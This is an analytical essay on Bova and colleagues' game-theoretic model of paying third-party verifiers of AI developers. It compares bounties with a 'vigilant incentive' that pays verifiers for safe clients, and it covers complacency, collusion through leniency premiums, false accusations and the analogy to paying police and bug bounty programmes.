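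Both versions of the paper print these inequalities the wrong way round, with *p* greater than 1/*s* and 1/(3*s*) instead of less. Han and colleagues give the conditions correctly, as a disaster risk above 1 − 1/*s* and above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The printed payoff for an unsafe developer against a safe rival also lacks a factor of *s*. Without it, the lower threshold would be *p* < 1/(2 + *s*), which contradicts the 1/(3*s*) used in the rest of the paper. These look like notation errors, since the accompanying text correctly says developers are safe when the risk is high.

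The zone's boundaries depend on some strong assumptions. A 33% chance of disaster counts as acceptable only because the model assumes that a disaster harms nobody but the developer. If it killed strangers, society would want safety at much lower risks. The boundaries also depend on the number of competitors. Han and colleagues show that with *N* developers in one race, the lower threshold falls to 1/(*N* × *H*<sub>*N*</sub>), where *H*<sub>*N*</sub> is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With five developers and the same speed advantage, the risk has to exceed 94% before they choose safety, because at least one of them is more likely to cut corners and win.

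The thresholds also apply only when the prize is close enough to outweigh what developers earn along the way. If the prize is very distant, speed hardly matters, and Han and colleagues find that developers may be more cautious than society would like. Frontier developers behave as if the prize is close, so the near-term case is probably more relevant.

### How good checking changes conduct

In the example, a high-quality verifier reverses the developers' choice, so that safety now pays more. Against a safe rival, a developer earns 49 if it is safe and 44 if it is unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 39 if it is safe and 19.2 if it is unsafe. An unsafe developer has a 60% chance of getting caught and losing most of its lead, which gives a safe rival a chance at a prize it would otherwise have lost.

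The same comparison against an evenly split population shows how much the safe range grows. Safety does better when:

1/2 + *p*<sub>h</sub>/(1 + *φ*) > *ps*(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub>) + *p*<sub>h</sub>*φ*/(1 + *φ*) + *ps*(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub><sup>2</sup>)/2

With a detection rate of 0.6 and *φ* at 0.5, this condition becomes 0.9 > 0.2 + 0.72*ps*, so developers choose safety whenever *ps* is below about 0.97, compared with 0.33 without detection. Good checking removes nearly the whole dilemma zone, even though it misses four in ten unsafe developers.

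This result is not very sensitive to the details. Including the safety cost lowers the threshold to about 0.94. The paper's payoff table gives two caught developers a small share of the prize, although a footnote says they are barred, and using the table's version gives a threshold of about 0.89. All of these thresholds are far above the example's 0.6.

A developer in the example does best by following the conditional strategy, which is to be unsafe under a low-quality verifier and safe under a high-quality one. This is good for society as long as high-quality verifiers exist.

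### Solving the bounty game backwards

The verifiers move first, so they have to anticipate how developers will respond. Under a bounty, a verifier's payoff for each developer it checks is:

| Developers' strategy | High-quality verifier | Low-quality verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | *r*<sub>h</sub> = −1 | *r*<sub>l</sub> = 0 |
| Always unsafe | *r*<sub>h</sub> + *gp*<sub>h</sub> | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*<sub>l</sub> = 0 |
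| Conditional | *r*<sub>h</sub> = −1 | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*<sub>l</sub> = 0 |

A verifier earns the bounty only by catching unsafe developers. If it invests in quality, conditional developers act safely, so it catches nobody, collects no bounty and loses 1. If it doesn't invest, they act unsafely and it can't detect them, but it breaks even. It therefore chooses not to invest.

Bova and colleagues also simulated how verifiers and developers learn over time. When a verifier tries high-quality checking, developers become safe or conditional. The verifier then has nothing to catch and gives up, and developers that had become safe go back to cutting corners. In the long run no verifier invests in high-quality checking, and developers in the dilemma zone behave as if there were no verifiers.

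These simulations are a weak test of bounties because the bounty is too small. At 1.2 per catch and a detection rate of 0.6, a high-quality verifier earns an average of 0.72 from each unsafe developer, which is 0.28 short of the profit gap of 1. Even if every developer were always unsafe, the bounty would have to exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, before verifiers would invest in catching them. The plotted failure could therefore come from the small bounty as much as from developers' strategic behavior.

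But the argument from conditional developers holds for a bounty of any size. At a bounty of 3, a high-quality verifier gains 0.8 from each developer that is always unsafe, so verifiers start to invest. Developers then notice and become safe, and a high-quality verifier earns −1 again. Raising the bounty to 30 or 300 makes no difference, because there are no failures left to catch.

A larger bounty can even do harm if low-quality verifiers catch some unsafe conduct. Suppose they catch 10% of it. With a bounty of 3, a low-quality verifier with conditional clients earns 0.3 and a high-quality one still loses 1, a difference of 1.3. With a bounty of 30, the low-quality verifier earns 3 and the difference grows to 4. The government would be paying verifiers to check badly, since bad checking keeps their clients unsafe and so gives them failures to collect bounties on.

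Bova and colleagues conclude that a government cannot reduce risk by spending more on bounties. Their payoffs support a slightly weaker conclusion, that large bounties could produce bursts of good checking that don't last. While all verifiers are low-quality, conditional developers behave exactly like always-unsafe ones, so the population can drift from conditional to always-unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 would then tempt some verifiers to invest in better checking again. Developers would become safer for a while, but that would leave verifiers with few failures to catch and little reason to keep investing.

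Bounties may still appeal to a government that wants quick improvement in an industry full of reckless developers. But verifiers must be able to check well when the next dangerous model arrives, and by then they may have dismissed staff and stopped updating their tests.

### Accidental failures

The model treats all unsafe conduct as a choice, so a strong enough deterrent eliminates it. Real developers also make mistakes. Norwood may follow every safety procedure and still release an AI system with a fault it didn't know about. A verifier could earn bounties by catching such faults even if all its clients behaved well, which might keep the scheme working.

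Suppose a share *u* of developers remain unsafe by accident under a high-quality verifier. The verifier now earns −1 + *gp*<sub>h</sub>*u* per developer. If 5% remain unsafe, the bounty must exceed 1/(0.6 × 0.05), or about 33 times the profit gap, for this to be positive. The government's average cost is modest, since it pays only three bounties per hundred developers. But the verifier's income is very uneven. If it checks ten clients a year, it has about a 74% chance of catching nobody that year. A large firm could withstand this more easily than a new one.

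Occasional lucky catches by low-quality verifiers would be a bigger problem. Their conditional clients are all unsafe, so a low-quality verifier that detects only 3% of them catches three per hundred developers. A high-quality verifier catches the same number by finding 60% of the 5% that remain unsafe. Both would earn the same in bounties, but the high-quality verifier would have higher costs, so no bounty could make good checking more profitable.

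Bounties are therefore better suited to catching accidents than deliberate corner-cutting. They would work best where developers would make the same number of mistakes under any verifier, and where finding those mistakes takes skill. That may describe many technical faults in AI models, but it fits decisions about safety spending or release timing less well, because developers can adapt those decisions to the verifier they have.

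### When developers cannot see the verifier's quality

The bounty fails in the model because developers see their verifier's quality before they act. If they had to guess, they could not cut corners only when their verifier was low-quality, and the result would be very different.

Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which one player chooses whether to break a rule and another chooses whether to inspect. When neither sees the other's choice, rule-breaking settles at the level where inspecting just covers its cost. Inspectors would inspect more if rule-breaking rose above that level and stop if it fell below. With Bova and colleagues' numbers, the share of unsafe developers would settle at 1/(0.6*g*), where *g* is the bounty. A bounty of 3 gives 56% and a bounty of 10 gives 17%, so larger bounties would make developers safer.

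*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) provides some experimental support for this. In a laboratory, 200 people acted either as citizens, who could steal money from one another, or as inspectors, who could pay to detect theft. Stronger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts. They also increased inspection, although perfectly strategic players would have inspected no more than before.

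But the order of moves can reverse the effect. In *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, Andreozzi (2004) found that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations in an inspection game where the inspector moves first, as verifiers do in Bova and colleagues' model. The case against bounties therefore depends heavily on what developers know about their verifiers. Neither of these studies was about AI.

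Developers would probably know quite a lot about their verifiers' vigilance. Norwood negotiates Tarn's contract, gives Tarn access to the model and sees its draft reports, so after a year or two it should have a fair idea of how hard Tarn looks. But it could still misjudge a verifier that never finds anything, and it makes many training decisions before any verifier sees the model. AI probably falls between the two games, and closer to Bova and colleagues' version when developers and verifiers have worked together for a long time.

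A government could try to keep developers guessing, for example by having verifiers test without notice. Unannounced testing would be easier for released models, which anyone can query, than for unreleased ones, which a verifier can test only with the developer's help.

Catches would become rarer even if developers could only guess. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar game in which one AI system answers questions and another is rewarded for catching bad answers. As the answers improve, checking them brings fewer rewards and more false alarms. The paper's method keeps adjusting the rewards during training to deal with this. A government would find that much harder because it would need up-to-date estimates of how many developers were unsafe, and it hired the verifiers to find that out.

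### False accusations

A bounty also rewards a verifier for reporting failures that don't exist. Bova and colleagues expect verifiers to be tempted to invent or exaggerate failures, especially when developers are safe and there is little else to report, though their formal model doesn't include false accusations.

Raising the bounty to keep verifiers looking for rare failures can make it profitable to invent them. Suppose the government accepts one false claim in ten, and a failing report still costs Tarn $5 million in lost business. With the $15 million bounty, a false claim earns Tarn $1.5 million on average, for a net loss of $3.5 million. With the $105 million bounty needed when faults are rare, it earns $10.5 million on average, for a net profit of $5.5 million.

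False accusations also weaken the deterrent. If a verifier accuses 60% of unsafe developers and none of the safe ones, acting safely removes a 60% chance of a penalty. If it also accuses 30% of the safe ones, acting safely lowers that chance only from 60% to 30%, and some developers will decide that safety isn't worth the cost.

Software projects that pay for reports of security flaws have recently had this problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after receiving many that were AI-generated. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they had concluded that bounties gave people too strong an incentive to "make up 'problems' in bad faith".

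Google followed in October 2026, suspending most of its bounty programme for open-source software until 2027 because of a surge of automated reports, "the vast majority" of which were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The programme paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. These sums are far smaller than what would be needed to influence an AI verifier, yet they attracted more invalid reports than Google was willing to sort through.

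The curl and Google examples don't show that licensed verifiers would lie, because verifiers would have more to lose than anonymous strangers on the internet. A government could revoke the licence of a verifier that made things up, and with only a few verifiers it would soon notice who was doing it. But the examples do show that someone has to check every claim, and that this becomes a lot of work when claims are easy to produce. Checking would take even more work in AI safety, because an engineer can often confirm a software flaw by reproducing it, while experts may disagree for months about whether a model's answers would help someone build a biological weapon.

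Penalties for false accusations would help, but they also have costs. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* examines this trade-off for police officers. Stronger penalties for wrongful arrest reduce false arrests but increase crime, presumably because officers become reluctant to make doubtful arrests. If the penalties are very weak, however, investigations become careless, and strengthening the penalties reduces both crime and false convictions. By analogy, a government that offered bounties should penalize unfounded claims enough to discourage careless ones, but not so much that verifiers are afraid to report a danger they cannot fully prove. The right level would be hard to find, because the government often couldn't tell an honest mistake from an invention.

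Bova and colleagues also worry that bounties would make verifiers and developers hostile to each other. Many people who care about AI safety work for developers, and the two sides need to agree on what the risks are. This concern is more speculative than the others, and a verifier that is too friendly with its clients is also a danger. But developers control access to their systems, and if Tarn earned millions by failing Norwood, Norwood would have a strong reason to show Tarn as little as possible.

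### Bounties hidden in reputation scores

A government can create a bounty without meaning to if it publishes a ranking of verifiers by how many safety failures each has found, and gives the best-ranked ones more work. It pays nothing for any particular catch, but a verifier's future income now depends on how many it makes. If Tarn's clients are safe because they know Tarn is thorough, Tarn will fall down the ranking, and a rival with reckless clients could rise above it with much worse tests.

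Bova and colleagues warn against such rankings and recommend that reputation systems reward truthfulness instead. A truthful verifier passes safe models and fails dangerous ones, so its score should count correct passes as well as correct failures. This is harder than counting catches, since the government needs to know which passes were correct. Informal reputations also favor catches, because an evaluator that finds a frightening flaw in a famous model is likely to get more press coverage than one that finds nothing after months of careful work.

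In a market where developers choose their verifier, the verifier also has an incentive not to catch failures. Frequent catches may impress the government and the press but drive clients away. A verifier could therefore report many minor faults, which help its score and cause its clients little trouble, while avoiding the serious ones that would delay a release.

### Why bug bounties differ

Bug bounties are the obvious counterexample. Many technology companies have paid outside researchers for years to find security flaws, and researchers still take part and find them. Bova and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes find flaws consistently and cost about as much as employing a few more software engineers.

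According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium to critical flaws, on average, in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI also pays more for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps its engineers fix it. This rewards researchers for doing some of the checking, which may reduce the work of sorting real reports from false ones.

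These bounty programmes work because the company wants to know about the flaws, so it has little reason to hide them from the researchers it invites. When a researcher reports a flaw, OpenAI pays a bounty it set itself and spends some engineering time, whereas a failing report from a verifier could delay a product or let a competitor take the lead. Better researchers also tend to earn more, while in Bova and colleagues' model better verifiers earn less before any incentive is added.

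The supply of security flaws is also different, because most of these failures are accidental. Programmers keep making mistakes even when they know that people will look for them, and new features bring new flaws. Researchers can therefore keep earning bounties even when a company takes security seriously. OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for testing features it has just launched.

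Bug bounties are a useful addition to verification but a poor replacement for it. Researchers report the flaws they happen to find, and nobody has to certify that the search was complete. Bova and colleagues add that such programmes may miss problems built into a system's design. Outsiders also cannot check whether a developer's managers ignored a warning.

A government could spoil a bug bounty by using it for enforcement. If regulators fined OpenAI or delayed its releases over what outside researchers reported, OpenAI would have a reason to lower the rewards, exclude its riskiest products or require researchers to keep quiet. If the government took over the payments to prevent this, it would be running the bounty scheme in the model, and developers would have good reason to hide failures and find out who was looking for them.

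## Paying verifiers unless they miss a failure

Under a bounty, a verifier that makes its clients safe earns nothing for doing so, because there are no failures to catch. Bova and colleagues instead propose the vigilant incentive, which also pays verifiers for their safe clients. The government pays every verifier a fixed amount *g* for each developer it checks, and takes the payment back if the developer was unsafe and the verifier failed to notice.

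Suppose a thorough check of Norwood's AI model costs Tarn $1 million more than a cursory one. Norwood is a conditional developer, so it takes care only if it sees that Tarn is thorough. The government pays Tarn $2 million. If Tarn is thorough, Norwood is safe and Tarn keeps the payment, which leaves it $1 million after the extra cost. If Tarn is cursory, Norwood cuts corners, and Tarn misses it and has to return the $2 million. The government doesn't need to judge Tarn's methods, but it does need to find out later that Norwood was unsafe, which always happens in the paper's model.

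A flat subsidy of $2 million would not change Tarn's choice, because Tarn would keep it either way. Generous pay might make some people more honest even if they could not lose it. Rasmusen (1992) suggests that better-paid workers steal less from their employers because they have less desire for extra money. This could apply to Tarn's biologists, but Tarn's owners would probably still want another million.

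### How large the payment must be

The table gives a verifier's payoff per developer under the vigilant incentive. It uses the earlier example, with a payment of 1.2, a profit gap of 1 and detection rates of 0.6 and 0.

| Developers' strategy | High-quality verifier | Low-quality verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | *r*<sub>h</sub> + *g* = 0.2 | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *g* = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | *r*<sub>h</sub> + *gp*<sub>h</sub><sup>2</sup> = −0.57 | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup> = 0 |
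| Conditional | *r*<sub>h</sub> + *g* = 0.2 | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup> = 0 |

Good checking pays better only in the last row. Conditional developers are safe under a high-quality verifier, which therefore keeps the whole payment. They are unsafe under a low-quality one, which keeps the payment only when it happens to catch them. High-quality checking is more profitable when:

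*r*<sub>h</sub> + *g* > *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup>

Moving the terms with *g* to one side gives the smallest payment that works:

*g* > (*r*<sub>l</sub> − *r*<sub>h</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup>)

The numerator is the profit gap, and the denominator is the chance that a low-quality verifier loses its payment. If low-quality verifiers never catch a failure, the payment only has to exceed the profit gap. The payment has to be larger if they sometimes catch one, because they keep the money when they do.

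Neither version of the paper explains why the detection rate is squared, but the developers' payoffs suggest a reason. Developers race in pairs, and when both are unsafe, one of them escapes unless the verifier catches both. If the verifier catches each with probability *p*<sub>l</sub>, independently, it catches both with probability *p*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup>. A verifier that detects half of all unsafe conduct would then keep its payment only a quarter of the time. The square therefore makes the rule harsher than one that takes back only the payment for the developer that escaped. With a profit gap of 1, the two rules require these payments:

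| Low-quality detection rate | Both must be caught (1 − *p*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup>) | Each developer counts separately (1 − *p*<sub>l</sub>) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Bova and colleagues' simulations may not square the detection rate consistently. According to their payoffs, a high-quality verifier with always-unsafe clients earns more than a low-quality one only if 0.36*g* exceeds 1, which requires a payment above 2.78. But their appendix reports that a payment of 2 is enough. That would be correct if the rate of 0.6 were not squared, because the threshold would then be 1.67. The main result doesn't depend on this, because it assumes that low-quality verifiers detect nothing, so their rate is zero whether or not it is squared.

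### Payment for safe clients

If each developer counts separately, the vigilant incentive pays what a bounty of the same size would pay, plus the same amount for every safe developer. Good verifiers earn more of this extra money than bad ones only if good checking makes developers safe.

Accidental failures cause much less trouble for this scheme than for bounties. Suppose 5% of developers remain unsafe by accident under a high-quality verifier, which catches 60% of them. It loses its payment for the 2% it misses and keeps the other 98%. If all of a low-quality verifier's clients cut corners and it catches none, it keeps nothing. The payment then has to exceed 1/0.98, or about 1.02, whereas a bounty would have to exceed 33. If the low-quality verifier catches 3% of its clients by luck, the required payment rises only to 1.05, while no bounty would work.

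But suppose that 5% of developers are unsafe whichever verifier they have. The low-quality verifier keeps 95% of its money and the high-quality one keeps 98%. To cover a profit gap of 1 with this difference of three percentage points, the payment must exceed 33, the same as the bounty. The vigilant incentive is cheap because it pays verifiers for deterring unsafe conduct. For faults that developers would make under any verifier, it is no stronger than a bounty and costs much more, because the government also pays verifiers for all the safe developers.

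### How the model represents learning

If verifiers and developers could work all of this out in advance, every verifier would be high-quality once the payment exceeded 1, and every developer in the dilemma zone would be safe. Bova and colleagues doubt that firms could plan this well in a new industry, where nobody knows how hard the next system will be to evaluate. They therefore assume that firms learn by copying others that earn more, as developers did in the bounty version. They admit that large companies may plan further ahead.

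The method, called evolutionary game theory, starts with a population in which everyone uses the same strategy. One firm then tries a different one. If it earns more, others tend to copy it, though by chance a more profitable strategy may die out or a less profitable one may spread. Bova and colleagues assume that firms try new strategies so rarely that each one either disappears or takes over before anyone tries another.

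The probability that it takes over is its fixation probability. In a population of 50, it is:

*ρ* = 1 / (1 + Σ<sub>*j*=1…49</sub> e<sup>−*β*(*f*(1) + … + *f*(*j*))</sup>)

Here *f*(*k*) is how much more the new strategy earns than the old one when *k* firms have adopted it, and *β* is the learning rate. If the strategies earn the same, every exponential equals 1 and the probability is 1/50, or 2%. A takeover by luck alone is called neutral drift.

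In the example, the odds that a strategy takes over depend heavily on payoffs. Under low-quality verifiers, a single unsafe developer among 49 safe ones has a 23% chance of its strategy taking over, while a single safe developer among unsafe ones has less than one chance in a billion. Under high-quality verifiers, the single safe developer's chance rises to 31%.

Because experiments are so rare, all the verifiers nearly always follow one strategy and all the developers follow one strategy. Verifiers have two strategies and developers have three, so the industry has six possible states. The fixation probabilities determine how often the industry moves from one state to another. A system that moves between states with fixed probabilities is a Markov chain, so we can calculate the share of time the industry spends in each state over the long run.

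Bova and colleagues choose the learning rate so that a firm has about a 90% chance of copying another whose payoff is one standard deviation higher. Their appendix refers to separate rates for the two populations, but they print only one, 0.02. That rate suits developers, whose payoffs differ by tens of units. It cannot also be the verifiers' rate, because a verifier would then copy a rival that earned 0.2 more only 50.1% of the time. A rate of about 4 fits the 90% rule for the verifier payoffs above.

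### The cycle at a payment of 1.2

Bova and colleagues set the payment at 1.2, slightly above the minimum, so that verifiers learn faster. With the example's payoffs and learning rates of 0.02 for developers and 4 for verifiers, the long-run shares are roughly:

| Verifiers | Developers | Conduct | Likeliest next change | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality | Conditional | Safe | Developers drift to always safe | 62% |
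| Low-quality | Always unsafe | Unsafe | Developers drift to conditional | 32% |
| Low-quality | Always safe | Safe | Developers start to cut corners | 3% |
| Low-quality | Conditional | Unsafe | Verifiers become high-quality | 2% |
| High-quality | Always safe | Safe | Verifiers become low-quality | 1% |
| High-quality | Always unsafe | Unsafe | Verifiers become low-quality | Almost none |

Suppose the industry starts with low-quality verifiers and always-unsafe developers. A verifier that tried to improve would catch both unsafe developers in a race only 36% of the time, so it would earn −0.57 rather than 0. The developers therefore have to change first. A developer that becomes conditional still acts unsafely while verifiers are low-quality, so its earnings stay the same. The conditional strategy can spread only by neutral drift, which is slow.

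Once all developers are conditional, a verifier that improves earns 0.2 instead of 0. Its clients notice and become safe, so it keeps its payment. Other verifiers copy it, and high-quality checking takes over in about 55% of such attempts. With a payment of 1.05, the gain would be only 0.05, and the chance of a takeover would fall to about 18%. Under a bounty this step fails, and in the same calculation the industry spends about half its time in each of the two low-quality states where developers are unsafe.

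High-quality verifiers and conditional developers are fairly stable together. A verifier that stops checking properly loses its payment, because its clients start to behave unsafely and it misses this. A developer that switches to always being unsafe usually gets caught and earns less.

The weakness is that, while every verifier is good, conditional developers and always-safe developers both act safely and earn the same, so developers can drift from one strategy to the other. If they all become always safe, a verifier can keep its payment without being good. Verifiers quickly drop their expensive tests, which raises their earnings from 0.2 to 1.2. Bova and colleagues call this complacency. Soon a developer discovers that it can cut corners unnoticed, and the others follow. The industry then returns to one of the two unsafe states with low-quality verifiers.

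The opportunism of conditional developers therefore makes good checking unprofitable under a bounty, but it keeps verifiers alert under the vigilant incentive, because a verifier that relaxes will soon have unsafe clients and lose its payment. Verifiers become complacent when developers have become so reliably safe that verifiers can stop checking without consequences.

The exact shares deserve little weight. With a verifier learning rate of 1 instead of 4, the main safe state lasts 56% of the time rather than 62%. The model also counts time in experiments, not years, so a third of the time in the worst state could mean a short lapse or a decade. Bova and colleagues report the same general pattern, in which high-quality checking becomes common but not universal.

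The drift towards always-safe developers also depends on the assumption that every verifier is identical. If a few poor verifiers remained in business, conditional developers would sometimes profit from meeting one, which would slow the drift. But in practice, developers also have to spend effort judging how good their verifier is. Some might stop bothering after years under strict verifiers, which would bring complacency sooner.

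Over the cycle, the government pays 1.2 per developer while developers are safe and takes the money back while they are unsafe, so its long-run average spending is about 0.8. Most of this goes to verifiers that check well. During the complacent 3% of the time, the government pays verifiers that are doing nothing useful, and it can't tell because there are no failures.

### When developers pay for leniency

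Bova and colleagues assign each developer a verifier and do not model collusion, but they expect that developers in an open market would pay more to verifiers they believed would evaluate them favourably. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "rubber stamping" in such a market.

In the model, this favour can enter only through the profit gap. If developers pay a premium *m* for leniency, a low-quality verifier earns *r*<sub>l</sub> + *m* before any government payment. The condition becomes:

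*g* > (*r*<sub>l</sub> − *r*<sub>h</sub> + *m*) / (1 − *p*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup>)

With a payment of 1.2, a high-quality verifier earns only 0.2 more than a low-quality one. Norwood could reverse this advantage by offering a lenient verifier slightly more than 0.2.

The developers' payoffs suggest how much more Norwood might offer. Suppose, unlike in the model, that Norwood and its rival have different verifiers. If the rival is safe, Norwood earns 49 by being safe under a strict verifier and 60 by being unsafe under a lenient one. It would pay up to 11 for the lenient one, so the government's payment would have to exceed 12 to rule out a deal. If the rival already has a lenient verifier and is unsafe, Norwood earns −1 by staying safe under a strict verifier and 30 by being unsafe under a lenient one too. It would then pay up to 31, so the government's payment would have to exceed 32. Bova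 and colleagues warn that a large enough prize for being first could outweigh any incentive a government might offer.

These are upper limits. Careless checking takes little skill, so if many verifiers offered it, competition would keep the premium down. If only a few were licensed, they could charge more. Norwood would also pay less if it expected a penalty of its own when the government discovered its unsafe conduct.

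Bova and colleagues suggest that some developers might instead pay extra for a strict verifier, either for its prestige or to keep users' trust when a competitor has a more reliable evaluation. In that case *m* is negative and the government can pay less. If *m* reached −1, good verifiers would need no incentive. But this requires users to tell reliable certificates from unreliable ones, which they will struggle to do.

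### Becker and Stigler's forfeited pay

A payment above 12 would leave a good verifier with a profit of more than 11 on each developer. Economists have long known that enforcers may need this sort of overpayment to stay honest. The classic treatment is Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which economists also cite in favour of rewarding enforcers for success. It considers enforcers who stand to lose either a wage above what they could earn elsewhere or a bond, a deposit they forfeit for misconduct.

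Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out the arithmetic. An enforcer earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* in another job. If she takes a bribe *b*, her employer finds out with probability *p* and dismisses her, which leaves her with *v*. Otherwise she keeps both the wage and the bribe. She is just willing to stay honest when:

*w* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*)

which gives a wage premium of:

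*w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If the bribe is $10,000 and the employer detects one bribe in five, the premium has to be $40,000, or $190,000 if the employer detects one in twenty. The premium corresponds to *g*, and the bribe to what a verifier gains from poor checking.

Becker and Stigler also suggested that the government could recover the cost by selling the job for the value of the premium. An honest enforcer would get the money back through her wages, and over her career she would earn no more than the market rate. By analogy, a government that paid verifiers 12 could charge them up to 11 for each client when it granted the licence. A good verifier would still break even, and a poor one would lose the fee as well as the payment.

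In theory, the government could save on monitoring by making the premium and the fee very large and rarely checking for misconduct. Olken points out that large entry fees would tempt the state to dismiss people without cause. A government that paid verifiers 12 would be similarly tempted, since it would recover 12 each time it declared that a verifier had missed a failure. Verifiers might refuse to take part unless an independent body decided such cases. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* adds that ideas of fairness, and constitutional rules that a punishment should fit the crime, limit how far governments can rely on severe penalties.

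Evidence from public hospitals in Buenos Aires supports the basic idea. Olken describes how Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied a corruption crackdown that began in 1996. They compared what hospitals paid for identical supplies, assuming that corrupt purchasing officers accept inflated prices. Prices fell by about 15% while monitoring was most intense, and were still about 10% below their original level when it eased.

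Over the whole period studied, hospitals with better-paid officers did not pay noticeably lower prices. Di Tella and Schargrodsky then allowed the effect of pay to vary with the intensity of monitoring. They found no clear effect while monitoring was most intense, when officers had good reason to behave whatever they earned. Pay did matter in the last period, when monitoring was moderate. Prices in that period were down from their pre-crackdown level by roughly 2.5 percentage points more where an officer's wage was 10% higher relative to what she could earn elsewhere. This fits Becker and Stigler's argument that a high wage deters misconduct only if there is a real chance of losing it. The study covers individual officials, though, and a company that loses one payment may have many others.

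The income at stake can even be dishonest. Olken also describes research by Niehaus and Sukhtankar on an Indian public works programme, where officials stole by adding invented workers to the payroll. When one type of project offered better opportunities for theft, officials stole less from another type, apparently to protect their future takings. A lenient verifier with many grateful clients might likewise be careful with each one, because it could lose the others after a scandal.

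### What the AI model adds

Becker and Stigler's enforcer loses her pay for misconduct, such as taking a bribe. Under the vigilant incentive, a verifier loses its payment whenever it misses an unsafe developer, whether the cause is corruption, laziness, outdated tests or a shared outlook with the client. The government therefore doesn't have to prove a bribe, but a careful verifier can lose its payment through bad luck. The penalty is also milder, since the verifier returns one payment and stays in business, while the enforcer loses her job.

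The model's larger addition is that developers respond to the quality of the checking. A conscientious verifier rarely loses its payment, because its clients have become safe, while a poor verifier's clients remain unsafe and it loses the payment. This is why a payment only slightly above the profit gap can be enough. The developers' response also explains complacency, which Becker and Stigler's wage formula leaves out because it treats the temptation to take a bribe as constant. Once all its clients have become safe, a verifier can neglect its work for a while without missing a failure.

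Research on inspection games gives another reason to focus on the checker's pay. Agarwal and colleagues describe a "paradox of penalties" that arises when neither side sees the other's choice. Heavier penalties for offenders lead inspectors to inspect less but don't change the rate of offending, which depends only on the inspector's own costs and rewards. A government that only raised fines for unsafe developers could therefore reduce checking without improving safety.

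Later work has not settled on paying for safe clients. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models developers, users, regulators and a "commentariat" that investigates developers or regulators. Its regulators earn a bounty for catching unsafe developers. They also benefit whenever users adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales. That income doesn't depend on catching anyone, so it could continue after the regulators had deterred all unsafe development. But a regulator that missed a failure would lose this income only if users found out and stopped using AI.

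## When the vigilant incentive works in the model

The example so far uses one payment, one detection rate and one penalty for unsafe developers. Bova and colleagues also varied these and several other settings one at a time. Their charts show the direction of each effect, and the model's payoffs show roughly where the scheme stops working and why.

### The size of the payment

In the simulations, average welfare jumps as soon as the payment exceeds the profit gap of 1, because verifiers copy whatever earns more. When developers are conditional and verifiers have a learning rate of 4, a verifier that starts checking well at a payment of 0.95 loses 0.05, and good checking takes over in about 0.001% of attempts, compared with 18% at a payment of 1.05. A government that slightly underestimates the profit gap would therefore get almost no good checking.

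The payment must also be high enough to attract verifiers. The model assumes that verifiers could earn nothing elsewhere, which Bova and colleagues admit is unlikely. AI experts have well-paid alternatives, so the real minimum payment could be higher.

Raising the payment beyond the threshold produces more good checking but eventually lowers average welfare. A large enough payment makes it profitable to check even developers that stay unsafe whatever the verifier does. Many of them work where the risk is low and the gain in speed is large, so welfare in the model is higher if they carry on. Good verifiers overregulate by catching them and slowing them down anyway.

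It is unclear how large a payment must be to cause this, because the paper's payoff table and appendix are inconsistent about when checking developers that are always unsafe is profitable. The threshold is 2.78 according to the table, but 1.67 if the simulations did not square the detection rate. A government could therefore safely overshoot the profit gap by 178% under the first threshold, but by only 67% under the second. The appendix's simulation, with a payment of 2, also sets the disaster risk at 80%. This is just above the dilemma zone, in a range where developers tend to be safe without any checking.

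The fall in welfare also depends on which situations go into the average. Bova and colleagues give equal weight to every combination of disaster risk from 0% to 100% and speed advantage from 1 to 5. Society in the model prefers risk-taking in about 60% of these combinations, and only 27% are in the dilemma zone. Someone who thinks dangerous races are more common than this should favour a larger payment.

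### Detection and punishment

Better detection can also be harmful in the model. With a speed advantage of 1.5, society wants developers to be safe when the disaster risk exceeds 33%. The payoffs imply that developers choose safety under a good verifier in these cases:

| Detection rate of good verifiers | Developers are safe when the disaster risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
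| 0.6 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0% |

A detection rate of 0.61 would match the two thresholds exactly, consistent with Bova and colleagues' finding that about 0.6 is best. At 0.8, developers would act safely even if there were almost no risk, and would give up speed that society values. At 0.3, good verifiers would fail to deter developers from unsafe conduct in about two-thirds of the dilemma zone. In the example, where the risk is 60%, good verifiers need to detect at least 38% of unsafe conduct.

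AI verifiers seem unlikely to be too good at detection. Brundage and colleagues conclude from other industries that audits have a poor record of finding deliberate fraud, and a developer that deliberately cuts corners on safety would try to hide it. The detection rate may also depend on how severe the danger is. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models it this way because more severe capabilities are probably harder for AI systems to achieve and call for different tests. A verifier with an average detection rate of 0.6 could therefore deter carelessness about moderate dangers while missing most of the severe ones.

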